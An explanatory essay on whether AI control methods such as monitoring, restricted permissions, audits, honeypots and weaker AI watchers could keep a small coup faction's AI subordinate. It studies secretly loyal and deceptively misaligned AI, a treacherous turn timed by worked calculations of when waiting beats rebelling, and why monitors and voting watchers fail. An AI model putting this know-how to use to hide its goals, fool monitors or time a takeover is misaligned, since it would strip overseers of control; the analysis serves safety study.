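# Could AI Control Techniques Keep a Ruling Faction's Own AI Subordinate?

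## What would the faction be trying to control, and with what methods?

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how people can get useful work out of a capable AI system when they cannot be sure what its goals are. Control researchers assume that alignment, the attempt to give an AI the right goals, may have failed. They look for ways to prevent serious harm anyway by monitoring what the AI does, limiting what it can access and testing it for signs of disloyalty. Most of this work assumes that the AI belongs to a company that has a security team and answers to a government. A ruling faction, meaning a small group of people who hold state power after seizing it with the help of AI, would have the same worry about its AI but far fewer means of dealing with it.

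Suppose a small group, say forty people, rules a country. Copies of one AI balance the power grid, clear payments, review surveillance feeds and fly armed drones. The same AI helped the group take power. Few of the forty are engineers. The AI has followed their orders so far, but could they tell if it was about to stop, and could they do anything about it?

### Why forty people might be enough

Even dictators have always needed soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a workforce to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this dependence naturally spreads power through a society. It says that mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Power is still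 fairly dispersed today. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

AI that outperforms human experts could remove the dependence. The three Forethought authors, writing in April 2025, have in mind systems well beyond those available then. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain does. The copies would work around the clock, and each might do a month's or a year's worth of thinking in a day. Robots could extend this to physical work. Plotters would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

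Forethought names three risk factors: singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

An AI workforce has singular loyalties if it openly obeys one leader or a small group. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. A military in a hurry might deploy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first, and only find out which one they obey during a constitutional crisis.

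A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition that someone puts into an AI to make it serve their interests. Forethought thinks the person most likely to do this is an executive at a leading AI company. Once one generation of the company's internal systems has the loyalty, the executive can tell them to build it into the next, and so on. Even if a military tests a system carefully when buying it, the tests may come several generations too late. The military's auditors may also have weaker AI than the company, or too little access to the model and its training data.

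Exclusive access means that a few people have much better AI than everyone else for things like strategic planning, weapons design and hacking. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading AI projects. AI that speeds up AI research could also reduce it, because the first project to have such AI might pull far ahead. Within a project, automation could reduce the number of people who need to use the best models. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if progress becomes very fast, a few months will be a long lead.

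The risk factors reinforce one another. An AI that openly obeys a chief executive can insert secret loyalties into its successors, and a secretly loyal AI can give its principal exclusive access by underperforming for everyone else.

The forty could have come to power by any mixture of these. Afterwards they could use AI to break strikes, and in time to replace even their own supporters. But each replacement removes a person who knew how some system worked and might have noticed it behaving oddly. A faction that used secret loyalties also knows from experience that people can hide them in an AI, and has reason to fear that one of the forty, or an engineer they have since dismissed, has hidden another.

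### Estimates that assume an obedient AI

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a piece by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) for Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The group of forty in the example is slightly too large to fall under this estimate. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. The author keeps this figure low mainly because the company's own government would probably notice a firm growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. All of these figures have wide ranges and mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so 23% is best read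 as one informed person's judgement.

The figure is also conditional on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arriving this century, and on someone solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The forty would want to know whether their own AI met that second condition.

*Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* also opens by supposing that luck holds and alignment gets solved. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guess that if AI itself does not take over first, there is a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator. Their scenario assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, but that nobody can confidently check what goals it has. The group admits that these assumptions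 are in tension, since it is unclear how people could make sure an AI has the right goals if they cannot tell what its goals are, and adds that the assumption of solved alignment might very well be false.

The assumption makes sense as a way to separate the danger that comes from people from the danger that comes from AI, but it means that the estimates can't be used to tell whether a faction would stay in charge of its own AI. If, purely for illustration, there is a 60% chance that alignment is solved by the time superintelligence arrives, then the chance of rule by fewer than 25 people over an obedient AI is 0.6 × 0.23, or about 14%. The estimate doesn't cover the other 40% of cases. In some of them a small group might still seize a state, perhaps only until the AI took power for itself, and those are the cases in which the faction would need control methods that work.

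### Misaligned AI, and whom to trust

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey for policymakers, defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Here the overseers are the forty, so an AI is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones they intended. An AI that still cared about the constitution would therefore be misaligned from the faction's point of view, even if its original developers approved of it.

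Misalignment can arise by accident. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but didn't make them right more often. The AI may also draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place instead. During training, an agent whose goal was the coin would have behaved the same way as one whose goal was to reach that place.

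How much this matters depends on where the AI works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a deployment that affect the risk of losing control: how critical the systems the AI deals with are (energy grids and financial systems, for example), what channels it has for affecting the world, and what actions it has authority to take. The running example is close to the worst case on all three, and it may not be far-fetched. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects that every country's military would eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries, and warns that severely misaligned systems on opposing sides might cooperate to disempower both governments. Experts disagree widely about these risks. Some consider loss of control implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities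 or because they think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Control research deals with this uncertainty by sorting AI systems into untrusted and trusted models. An untrusted model is a capable AI that may be perfectly loyal, but whose overseers cannot rule out that it is misaligned. A trusted model is a weaker AI that overseers judge unlikely to plot against them and use to watch the stronger one. Trust is a matter of degree, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, refers only to "relatively trusted weaker systems". The AI that runs the forty's country is untrusted in this sense, and would remain so however long it obeyed.

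### The four methods

Monitoring means checking what the AI does while it works. Overseers can look at the system's inputs and outputs, the written reasoning that many models produce before answering, or activity inside the model. The tools range from simple filters and event logs to software that flags anything unusual. The *Singapore Consensus* lists combining humans with weaker, relatively trusted AI as a line of research for overseeing systems cleverer than the people in charge of them. In the example, a trusted model might read each instruction that the AI sends to the grid and hold back the strange ones until a person has looked at them. Developers monitor nearly all leading AI systems, though with varying rigour, and nobody has yet verified that the AI systems doing the overseeing are aligned.

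Restricted permissions limit which systems, data and equipment an AI can reach or change. Under the rule that security engineers call least privilege, an AI agent gets only the access its current task requires, that access changes with the task, and anything more needs explicit authorisation. Some actions can be blocked, and others can require a person's approval each time. The copy that balances the grid, for example, would have no access to the drones. Developers usually add isolation, so that the agent works in a closed environment without general access to networks or sensitive files. They also want a way to interrupt the agent. In the *Singapore Consensus*, this includes stopping the agent and pausing, redirecting or reversing its actions, through mechanisms it cannot tamper with. Guidance from Singapore, China and the United States largely agrees on least privilege, but the principle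 is not yet an enforceable rule.

An audit is a planned examination of an AI, its training and its records for hidden goals. Forethought recommends that auditors looking for secret loyalties examine the model, its training data and its training code. Some developers also use interpretability, a set of techniques for working out what a model represents internally, though how much it adds to simpler methods is still unclear. Auditors can also check the AI's logs. A good log lets an authorised person reconstruct what an agent did, which tools it used and with what results, and shows signs of tampering if anyone alters it. The forty's auditors might, for instance, search a month of payment records for transfers that nobody ordered.

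A honeypot is an opportunity to misbehave, staged to see whether the AI takes it. For an hour, the forty might make the drone system appear to accept orders without a human signature. AI developers already run similar tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they check whether models secretly pursue goals that conflict with the developers' intentions, and evaluators have also given models unrealistic tasks to see whether they would falsely mark them as complete. The overseers learn something from a honeypot only if the AI believes it is real, and current models regularly recognise when they are being tested.

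### What a company has and the forty may not

These methods grew up in and around AI companies, and all four take for granted five things that a company can usually count on.

1. Reliable staff. Somebody competent and honest has to read the alerts, approve the risky actions and look after the logs. The *Singapore Consensus* divides such duties among model developers, agent developers, the organisations that deploy the agents, cloud providers and outside evaluators, and holds that no single actor can ensure an agent's safety. The AI Futures Project would go further and have no one person or AI understand the whole monitoring system. That is sensible security, but it takes a lot of people.

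2. An AI that people can stop cheaply. A company that withdraws a doubtful model loses time and revenue. If the forty stop theirs, they may lose electricity and payments, and they will have to weigh every suspicion against that.

3. Limited damage from any one act. Approval gates and rollback exist because some actions are worse than others, and overseers who miss one bad action usually get another chance to notice. This is plausible for an agent that writes software. It is much less so for one that flies the armed drones, given how small a part of an army has been enough for past coups.

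4. Information that does not pass through the AI. The *Singapore Consensus* asks for monitoring that runs independently of the agent and does not rely on the agent's own reports. A company can compare an agent's account of its work with server records, customers' complaints and the news. In the example the AI handles both the surveillance and the payments, so most of what the forty know about their own country has already been through the system they want to check.

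5. Outsiders who can check. Companies have regulators, independent evaluators, customers and competitors, any of whom may find what the company's own people missed or preferred not to see. A faction that has just seized a state has probably shut down or frightened off its domestic equivalents. It could invite experts from a foreign government or a rival AI company, but they would need deep access to the systems that keep the faction in power, and they might want something other than an honest result.

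## Does an AI that hands over power prove its loyalty?

The AI took over a country and then gave it to the forty, which is one piece of evidence about its loyalty. If it had wanted power for itself, that would have been a good moment to keep it. Perhaps the forty don't need monitors and honeypots, because the AI has already passed a harder test than any they could stage.

A commenter on Forethought's report argued that handing over power is evidence of alignment. After a successful AI-assisted coup, people know that AI can take over a country, that somebody was able to tell it to, and that it handed the power back to whoever asked. A misaligned AI would have had an unusually easy chance to keep power, since plotters have to trust the AI with the seizure itself and can't easily use ordinary people to oversee it. If the AI let that chance go, the commenter reasoned, alignment was probably going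 well, and the remaining risk of an AI takeover should be much lower.

The argument came up in a dispute about priorities. Other commenters had suggested that a human takeover might even be welcome if it prevented an AI takeover and were only a tenth as bad. If a human takeover also displaced all other outcomes in proportion to their likelihood, anyone who put the chance of AI takeover above 10% should welcome a higher chance of a human one. The reply was that coups that go to plan happen mostly where alignment was going well anyway, so they mostly replace futures in which nobody would have taken over. The reply was about what a coup prevents, but a coup leader could also take comfort from it, because it suggests that a coup that goes to plan is a sign of successful alignment.

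### The update in numbers

How much the handover should reassure the forty depends on how often a disloyal AI would also hand over power. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose 1,000 factions are each about to ask their AI to seize a country for them. In 700 of them the AI is loyal, meaning that it has the goals the faction intended. A loyal AI hands over power 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the coup might fail, for example, or the AI might misunderstand who is supposed to be in charge. So 665 factions receive power from a loyal AI.

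If a disloyal AI hands over power only 10% of the time, 30 of the 300 factions with a disloyal AI also receive power. Of the 695 factions now ruling a country, 665, or about 96%, have a loyal AI. A faction that started out 70% confident in its AI's loyalty therefore has good reason to be more confident.

If a disloyal AI hands over power 80% of the time, though, 240 of those 300 factions come to power. That makes 905 ruling factions, of which only 665, or about 73%, have a loyal AI. The forty would have seen their AI conquer a country for them and learned almost nothing about whether it was loyal.

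The handover multiplies the odds of loyalty by the ratio between the two handover rates, which is 9.5 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. How difficult or impressive the coup was matters only if it affects one of those rates.

| Chance that a disloyal AI hands over power | Belief in loyalty afterwards, starting from 70% | Belief in loyalty afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 90% |
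| 50% | 82% | 66% |
| 80% | 73% | 54% |
| 95% | 70% | 50% |
| 100% | 69% | 49% |

In the bottom row, the handover slightly lowers the estimated probability that the AI is loyal, because in that case a disloyal AI always hands over power, while a loyal one sometimes fails to.

The forty don't know which row they are in. Suppose they think a disloyal AI is equally likely to be hasty (and hand over power 10% of the time) or patient (80%). Then 15 factions with a hasty AI and 120 with a patient one come to power alongside the 665 with a loyal one, and the forty's belief that their AI is loyal ends up at about 83%. But if it is disloyal, there is a nearly nine in ten chance that it is patient, because most hasty AIs would not have handed over power.

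Forethought points out that people are less likely to stage a coup with an AI that is obviously misaligned. A disloyal AI used in a coup has therefore usually managed to look loyal for some time, which is a reason to take the lower rows of the table more seriously than the top one.

An AI could also be secretly loyal to just one of the forty. It would be disloyal to the group, but it would still hand over power almost every time, because its principal is one of the people receiving that power.

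### Why a disloyal AI might hand over power

A Forethought report discusses coups in which the plotters have failed to align their AI without realising it. The AI is deceptively misaligned, meaning that it hides goals of its own. According to the report, such a coup "might well temporarily succeed", until the AI seizes power itself. Until then, the plotters would have all the evidence of loyalty that the forty have.

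One of the replies in the comments gives a reason for such an interval. A misaligned AI that found it convenient to take over a country by working through people might keep using them after the coup while it gathered more power. A human president can sign treaties and calm foreign governments, and officials are used to taking orders from one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that an AI-driven takeover is surely easier if the AI is assisting willing humans who are already powerful. It concludes that human power grabs will probably come before AI takeovers, and it assumes that the people who grabbed power would control the later superintelligence. But if willing humans make a takeover easier, a disloyal AI has a reason to look for them. Another comment called this divide and rule and compared it with the conquistadors, since the AI offers ambitious people more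 power and gains influence each time they accept.

It also matters how much the AI gives up. In the example, the AI still balances the grid, clears the payments and flies the drones after the coup. The forty have received only a set of offices and the AI's continued willingness to do as they ask. A disloyal AI could hand over all of that and take it back a few days later. The handover would be much stronger evidence of loyalty if the AI had lost something by it, for instance if soldiers loyal to the forty had taken physical control of the drones the next morning. The forty have no such soldiers, so the AI lost very little by handing over power.

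AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes what waiting might look like. In one of its two endings, a deceptive AI uses the rivalry between the United States and China to get itself deployed more and more widely. This is easy because the humans already wanted to deploy it. The AI makes sure the rollout goes smoothly, and it soon has so much influence over the American government that a shutdown is very unlikely. The government then quickly builds robots, and the AI turns on people only once there are enough robots to replace them. The scenario is a story, so it can't show how likely this is, but it does show that an AI could be helpful for a long time for reasons that have nothing to do with loyalty.

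The commenter who made the original argument also raised a case that complicates it. Suppose that after the coup the AI is practically certain to end up in control, but in the meantime it uses a human leader, who believes they are in charge, because that is convenient for international politics. If this counts as an AI takeover, the original argument that genuine human takeovers are rarely followed by AI takeovers survives, but only because the problem cases have been reclassified. If it counts as a human takeover, the argument fails, because an AI takeover is quite likely to follow. The commenter accepted that the practical upshot is the same either way. The label doesn't help the leader, to whom being in charge and being used by the AI look the same.

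### What would make it wait?

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by Joe Carlsmith, argues that a misaligned AI has a reason to behave well until it has enough power to stop pretending. People who discover that an AI is misaligned will usually shut it down or modify it, and either could stop it from achieving its goals. Carlsmith calls turning on people after gaining that power strategic betrayal. It is one version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and dangerously once it is strong.

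An AI strong enough to conquer a country might still hand over power because it needs people to keep it running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss when AI could keep growing its own population even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, and Lee thinks it might never happen. If Cotra is right, a disloyal AI may soon have no practical need for people, and the good behaviour the forty have seen from their AI may only cover the period when it had something to gain from behaving well. If Lee is right, the AI will still need people to repair power lines and make chips. That would be some comfort to the population but less to the forty, because an AI could control a country firmly while persuading or forcing people to do its physical work, and it wouldn't need these particular rulers to do so.

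Waiting is also risky for the AI. *Can the AI afford to wait?* points out that an AI which delays might never get another chance. Further training could change its goals, even by accident. Developers could apply new alignment techniques or replace it with a better model. The essay suggests that a calculating AI would choose when to act by comparing how fast its goals are likely to drift with how fast its chances of success are improving.

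In a simple version, again with invented numbers, an AI has a 60% chance of seizing power successfully today and would have a 90% chance in a year. There is a 10% chance that someone will retrain or replace it before then. Waiting gives it an overall chance of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so it waits. If the chance of retraining or replacement were 40%, waiting would give it only 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, and it would do better to act at once. Waiting and acting at once give the same chance of success when the chance of retraining or replacement is one in three.

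A year later, the same AI has a 90% chance of success, and waiting another year would raise it only to 95%. With the same 10% risk of being retrained or replaced while it waits, its overall chance would be 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, so it does better by acting immediately. This AI obeys for a year and then rebels, although its goals stay the same.

The forty should therefore also be careful about adding up good behaviour. Suppose they count the handover and nine later occasions on which the AI could have rebelled and didn't, and treat each as separate evidence with a ratio of 1.2. Their belief in its loyalty would rise from 70% to about 93%. But an AI that is waiting for more robots will behave well on all ten occasions for the same reason, so they learn very little from the last nine that they hadn't already learned from the first.

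An AI with hidden goals would probably risk less by waiting under the forty than at an AI company. A company regularly retrains and replaces its models, which could erase any hidden goals they had. The forty have few engineers and would probably have to ask the AI itself to do most of the work of training its successor. But the AI would have less to gain from waiting if it expected a foreign rival with better AI to overrun the country next year.

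All this assumes that a disloyal AI calculates sensibly, and several people who commented on the essay doubted that. One expected some AIs to try to break out early whether or not it was rational, and others to wait when they shouldn't. Another thought AIs were extremely unlikely to have fixed goals, in which case they would hardly rebel to protect them. A third argued that AIs of roughly human ability would be more likely to trade, bargain or ask for legal rights than to gamble on taking over. These objections make the 80% figure less reliable. Some of them would put the forty closer to the top of the table, since an impulsive disloyal AI would probably have shown itself during the coup.

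### Rivals abroad, and where the estimate should start

The other main reply in the comments was that a coup may end the AI race inside one country, but reckless competition with other countries could continue, and with it the risk that somebody builds a misaligned AI. The original author responded that AI must be very capable by the time it can take over a country, so if that country were far ahead of the others, it could probably end the international race soon afterwards. The original author also argued that a group willing to stage a coup at home would be willing to do this, but conceded that the argument doesn't work if the race is close.

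A close race would be a problem for the forty even if their AI were perfectly loyal, because they would have to keep replacing it with better versions. The handover is evidence about the AI that carried out the coup, and it applies to a successor only to the extent that training has preserved the first AI's goals. Suppose the forty are 96% sure that the first AI is loyal, and each new generation has a 5% chance of turning out disloyal. After five new generations, the chance that all the AIs have been loyal is 0.96 × 0.95⁵, or about 74%.

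In the same reply, the commenter also argued that the coup itself should lower people's confidence in the AI. Almost nobody wants a small group to seize power, and practical measures such as better information security and audits would make it harder. Some of these measures would also reduce the risk of AI takeover. If a coup has succeeded, the world has presumably neglected them, and it has probably neglected basic work on alignment too. The handover should raise confidence in the AI, but the commenter thought the coup's effect was much stronger.

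This applies especially to the forty, who know how their own coup went. Some of what helps a coup succeed is bad for alignment. Plotters may train an AI to hide its loyalties and get past other people's audits, put it into the armed forces without proper safeguards, and follow an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them. If the forty did these things, 70% may be too high a starting figure. If they start at 50% and a disloyal AI would hand over power 80% of the time, the handover raises their estimate to only about 54%, which is below the 70% they assumed before considering any of this.

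### How much control will the faction think it needs?

In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan suggested to Davidson that worrying about this might deter plotters from attempting a coup. An AI company that gave its AI a secret loyalty would have shown that an AI can hide its goals, so it should wonder whether the AI was hiding others. Even if the company's leaders were 95% sure of the AI's loyalty, there would be a one in 20 chance that their coup put the AI in charge. The heads of AI companies already seem to have comfortable lives, which gives them less reason to take that risk.

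Davidson was not convinced, because an AI can be able to deceive without being inclined to, and the company's own tests might provide good evidence about its inclinations (audits could add to the evidence from the handover in the same way). It would also probably be easier for a huge research effort to train a secret loyalty into an AI than for an AI to work out unaided how to pass every test. Davidson also expected many companies to deploy their AI widely anyway, because they wouldn't be very worried about misalignment. But he agreed that plotters would probably want to deploy their AI faster than they otherwise would, and that any who did worry about misalignment would hesitate.

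If people who doubt their AI's loyalty hesitate to attempt a coup, those who go through with one will tend to be the least worried. They are also the most likely to see the handover as proof that they were right to trust it.

How the forty interpret the handover could decide whether they use control methods at all. Suppose that without these methods a disloyal AI would certainly take over in the end, and the forty would lose everything. Suppose also that monitors, restrictions and audits would prevent half of these takeovers, but the forty would have to give up 5% of the value of their rule to use them. If they are 96% sure that the AI is loyal, control saves them about 2% of that value, which is less than they give up, so they would drop it. If they are 73% sure, it saves them about 13% and is well worthwhile. The difference in how sure they are comes entirely from their guess about how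 often a disloyal AI would have handed over power, which they have never been able to observe.

A disloyal AI might also predict how the forty will judge its loyalty. If it expects them to relax their controls after a handover, it gains more from handing over power than it would if they stayed suspicious, which makes it more likely to do so. A handover is therefore weaker evidence of loyalty the more the forty are known to rely on it. They would learn more from occasions when obeying meant a real loss for the AI, such as giving up the drones for good or letting people it didn't choose retrain it.

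## Could weaker AI systems watch the stronger one?

The forty can't tell from the handover whether their AI is loyal, so somebody has to keep checking what it does. Suppose it sends 10,000 instructions a day to power stations, banks and drones, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking alone would take 42 people working eight-hour shifts, which is two more than the faction has. An AI running a real country would probably send far more than 10,000 a day.

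The forty could hire human checkers, but each one might refuse an order or talk to the opposition. More checkers might not help much anyway. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, describes how, when agents work faster than people can follow, human reviewers come to trust the output too much, get worn down by repeated requests until they approve by reflex, and may in time lose the skills they need to oversee the work. AI watchers don't get tired, and the faction could run thousands of them on computers it already owns.

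Another copy of the strong AI would be the best-informed watcher, but if the strong AI is disloyal, the copy almost certainly shares its goals and so has the same reason to let a bad instruction through. A weaker model is easier to trust because it is worse at planning and keeping up a long deception, and people can test it on more of the situations it will meet. It may also be an older model that people used for years before the coup without trouble.

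But a weaker AI understands less of what it sees. If the strong AI reroutes power through a dozen substations at night, that could be routine maintenance or a step towards cutting off the building where the forty meet. The weaker AI might see that each instruction is valid but miss what they do together.

### What happens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones by having language models play four games. In each game, a Guard tries to keep control, and a Houdini, typically the more capable model, tries to get past it.

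The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' scores gives the expected result. If the Guard's score in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard that is 400 points behind therefore wins one time in eleven, or about 9%. Each model had separate scores as a Guard and as a Houdini. The researchers compared these with the model's general score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, to see how much greater general ability improved its play in each role. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the Houdini's general score is 400 points above the Guard's.

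| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

In Debate, the Guards succeeded about half the time, which a judge could match by guessing at random. In the other games a random player almost never wins, so the Guards did better than chance, but they still lost about nine times in ten. Their success rates fall further as the capability gap widens. For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention the American safety goal for nuclear reactors, which allows less than one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation.

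The task mattered as well as the gap. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis. In Backdoor Code it helped Houdinis more, because the smarter ones wrote more programs that worked, though they weren't any sneakier. The forty should therefore look for tasks that favour the watcher, such as judging between two opposed arguments. Judging a debate only works if the debaters really oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced ones might collaborate to deceive the judge.

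The rates in the table are for overseers who already use the best available chain of models. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which people then trust to oversee an even stronger one, and so on up to the strongest, and every step has to succeed.

In an example with invented scores, the strong AI is 800 points above the forty's trusted model, and the task gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable AI. If the trusted model watches the strong AI directly, it is effectively 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. In a chain of four equal steps, each overseer is effectively 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 0.76⁴, or about 33%, of the time. With eight steps, each overseer succeeds 85% of the time, but all eight must succeed, so the chain's success rate falls to 27%.

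The four-step chain works much better than watching the stronger AI directly, but it needs three intermediate models and people who can test each one before relying on it. Engels and colleagues find that a chain is no better than a single step when the task favours the AI being watched.

These results all come from games in which the Houdinis, models from early 2025 or before, played an assigned part. Describing an escape to a narrator is also much easier than escaping, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how well the forty's watchers would do. The forty should worry more about the tendency of oversight to get harder as the gap widens, because their AI will probably keep improving, and the gap will widen unless the watchers improve too.

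### Can a weak watcher do better than that?

Other research has found better results for weak watchers. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that more capable models generally make better monitors, but that a monitor also does better when it thinks for longer. It improves faster with extra thinking when it can read the other model's reasoning. So the forty could make up for some of a watcher's weakness by giving it more computing power.

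*ReplayRCA* (2026) offers similar evidence. In its tests of live supervision, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, produced a net gain of 27.5 points by intervening when AI agents were going wrong. The top model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gained 29.1. These two also did the most reasoning at each checkpoint. But all the failures were ordinary mistakes by the weaker agents in the test. A supervisor that catches such mistakes may still miss deliberate misbehavior by a more capable AI.

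Sometimes a watcher's instructions matter more than its capability. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) had nine models check whether an assistant had revealed another customer's data. In the most obvious cases, such as a blood group given as somebody's delivery address, a 20-line program made no mistakes, while the models averaged 61% and guessing would have scored 50%. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, although nine is a small sample. Telling the models what to look for raised their average by about 25 points, to 84%. The forty might do better with a weak watcher that has precise instructions than with a stronger one that has vague instructions.

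Xu also describes a limit that no instructions can remove. Some kinds of misbehaviour show up only when someone compares two runs. If an AI behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching, for example, the record of either run might look fine by itself. In the data-leak test, models that only imagined a second run did no better than chance, while models with a real second run and a rule for comparing the two got 90% right. The forty can make this comparison for work they can rerun, such as a payment calculation, but not for a night of drone patrols.

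A warning also has to reach somebody who can use it. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) staged used-car sales in which an AI seller hid a failing transmission. A very small monitor read the seller's reasoning and alerted the AI buyer. The alerts made buyers walk away more often, but weaker buyers often couldn't turn the warning into a fair counter-offer and accepted a bad deal. The forty would be worse off than those buyers, because they can't easily walk away from the AI that runs their power grid.

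### Resets, narrow supervisors and votes

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most hopeful account of AI watching AI. They ask whether an institution run by AI could keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years. One danger is that an AI's goals might gradually drift as it keeps learning. They suggest several ways to prevent this.

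If a job needs little memory, the institution could frequently reset the AI to a well-tested state. For an important or unfamiliar decision, it could start several fresh copies with the original goals, brief them differently and have them discuss what to do. Jobs that need long experience are harder, because a reset would erase the experience along with the drift. For these, AI supervisors with less context could retest the experienced AI often and block only catastrophic actions. Many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds could also judge a decision independently and go with the majority, which would remove any drift that is effectively random.

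The forty could borrow most of this. They could reset their payments AI to its tested state every night. The grid AI has to know the quirks of hundreds of power stations, so it could keep its memory while a simpler supervisor blocks any instruction that would black out the capital. This job suits a weak watcher because recognising a coming blackout is easier than judging the reason for every change in load.

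The proposals assume that someone has already solved alignment. The three authors suspect that people could solve it with enough time and effort, but they leave open whether anyone will, because they are asking what is feasible, not what is likely. This assumption is crucial for the forty. A nightly reset restores the goals the AI had when people tested it, which helps if the AI has drifted since then. But if the AI was disloyal all along and passed the tests, the reset brings back the same disloyal AI. Fresh copies would have the same hidden goals, so their agreement would prove very little.

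Some of the safeguards would still help. A disloyal AI that loses its memory every night will find it harder to carry a plan from one day to the next. The supervisor that blocks blackouts works against a disloyal AI as well as a drifting one, if the supervisor is loyal and sees the blackout coming.

The paper also describes a more drastic option, in which a very conservative institution halts technological progress so that its AI never faces a dilemma its original goals can't settle. A government with no rivals could perhaps do this without falling behind, but the forty have foreign competitors who would keep developing their technology.

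### Five watchers with the same blind spot

Voting sounds like a good way to make up for weak watchers. Suppose that five watchers check every instruction, that each misses 10% of the bad ones, and that the system blocks an instruction when at least three of them object. If their misses are independent, a bad instruction gets through only when three, four or all five watchers miss it, and the chance of that is

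10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

If there is also a 5% chance that all five share a flaw that makes them miss a bad instruction, the chance of missing one rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%, nearly seven times as high. All these figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

| Number of watchers | Bad instructions missed if misses are independent | With a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
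|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Adding more watchers cannot bring the last column below 5%. Halving the chance of a shared flaw would lower the figure for five watchers to 3.3%.

The average of 5.8% also makes the risk look more evenly spread than it is. If the flaw is permanent, watchers that miss one bad instruction because of it will keep missing others of the same kind. The forty would then have a 95% chance of being well protected and a 5% chance of having effectively no watchers.

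A stricter rule wouldn't fix this. The forty could block any instruction that even one watcher objects to, which would nearly eliminate independent misses but not those caused by the shared flaw. If each watcher wrongly objects to 2% of harmless instructions, the strict rule would block nearly 10% of them. At 10,000 instructions a day, that means about 960 false alarms, compared with about one under majority voting.

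Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often AI models get the same questions wrong. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for example whether one sentence follows from the other. All nine were wrong about 51 of the pairs, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong about fewer than one pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

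Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the judges are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. Here r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, and Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. But on the items where at least 80% of those people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes.

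Giving copies of one AI slightly different backgrounds before they vote doesn't help much either. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found that 21 set-ups were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation between errors was 0.53 for set-ups from the same model family and 0.34 for set-ups from different families. Changing the prompt added little compared with changing the model family.

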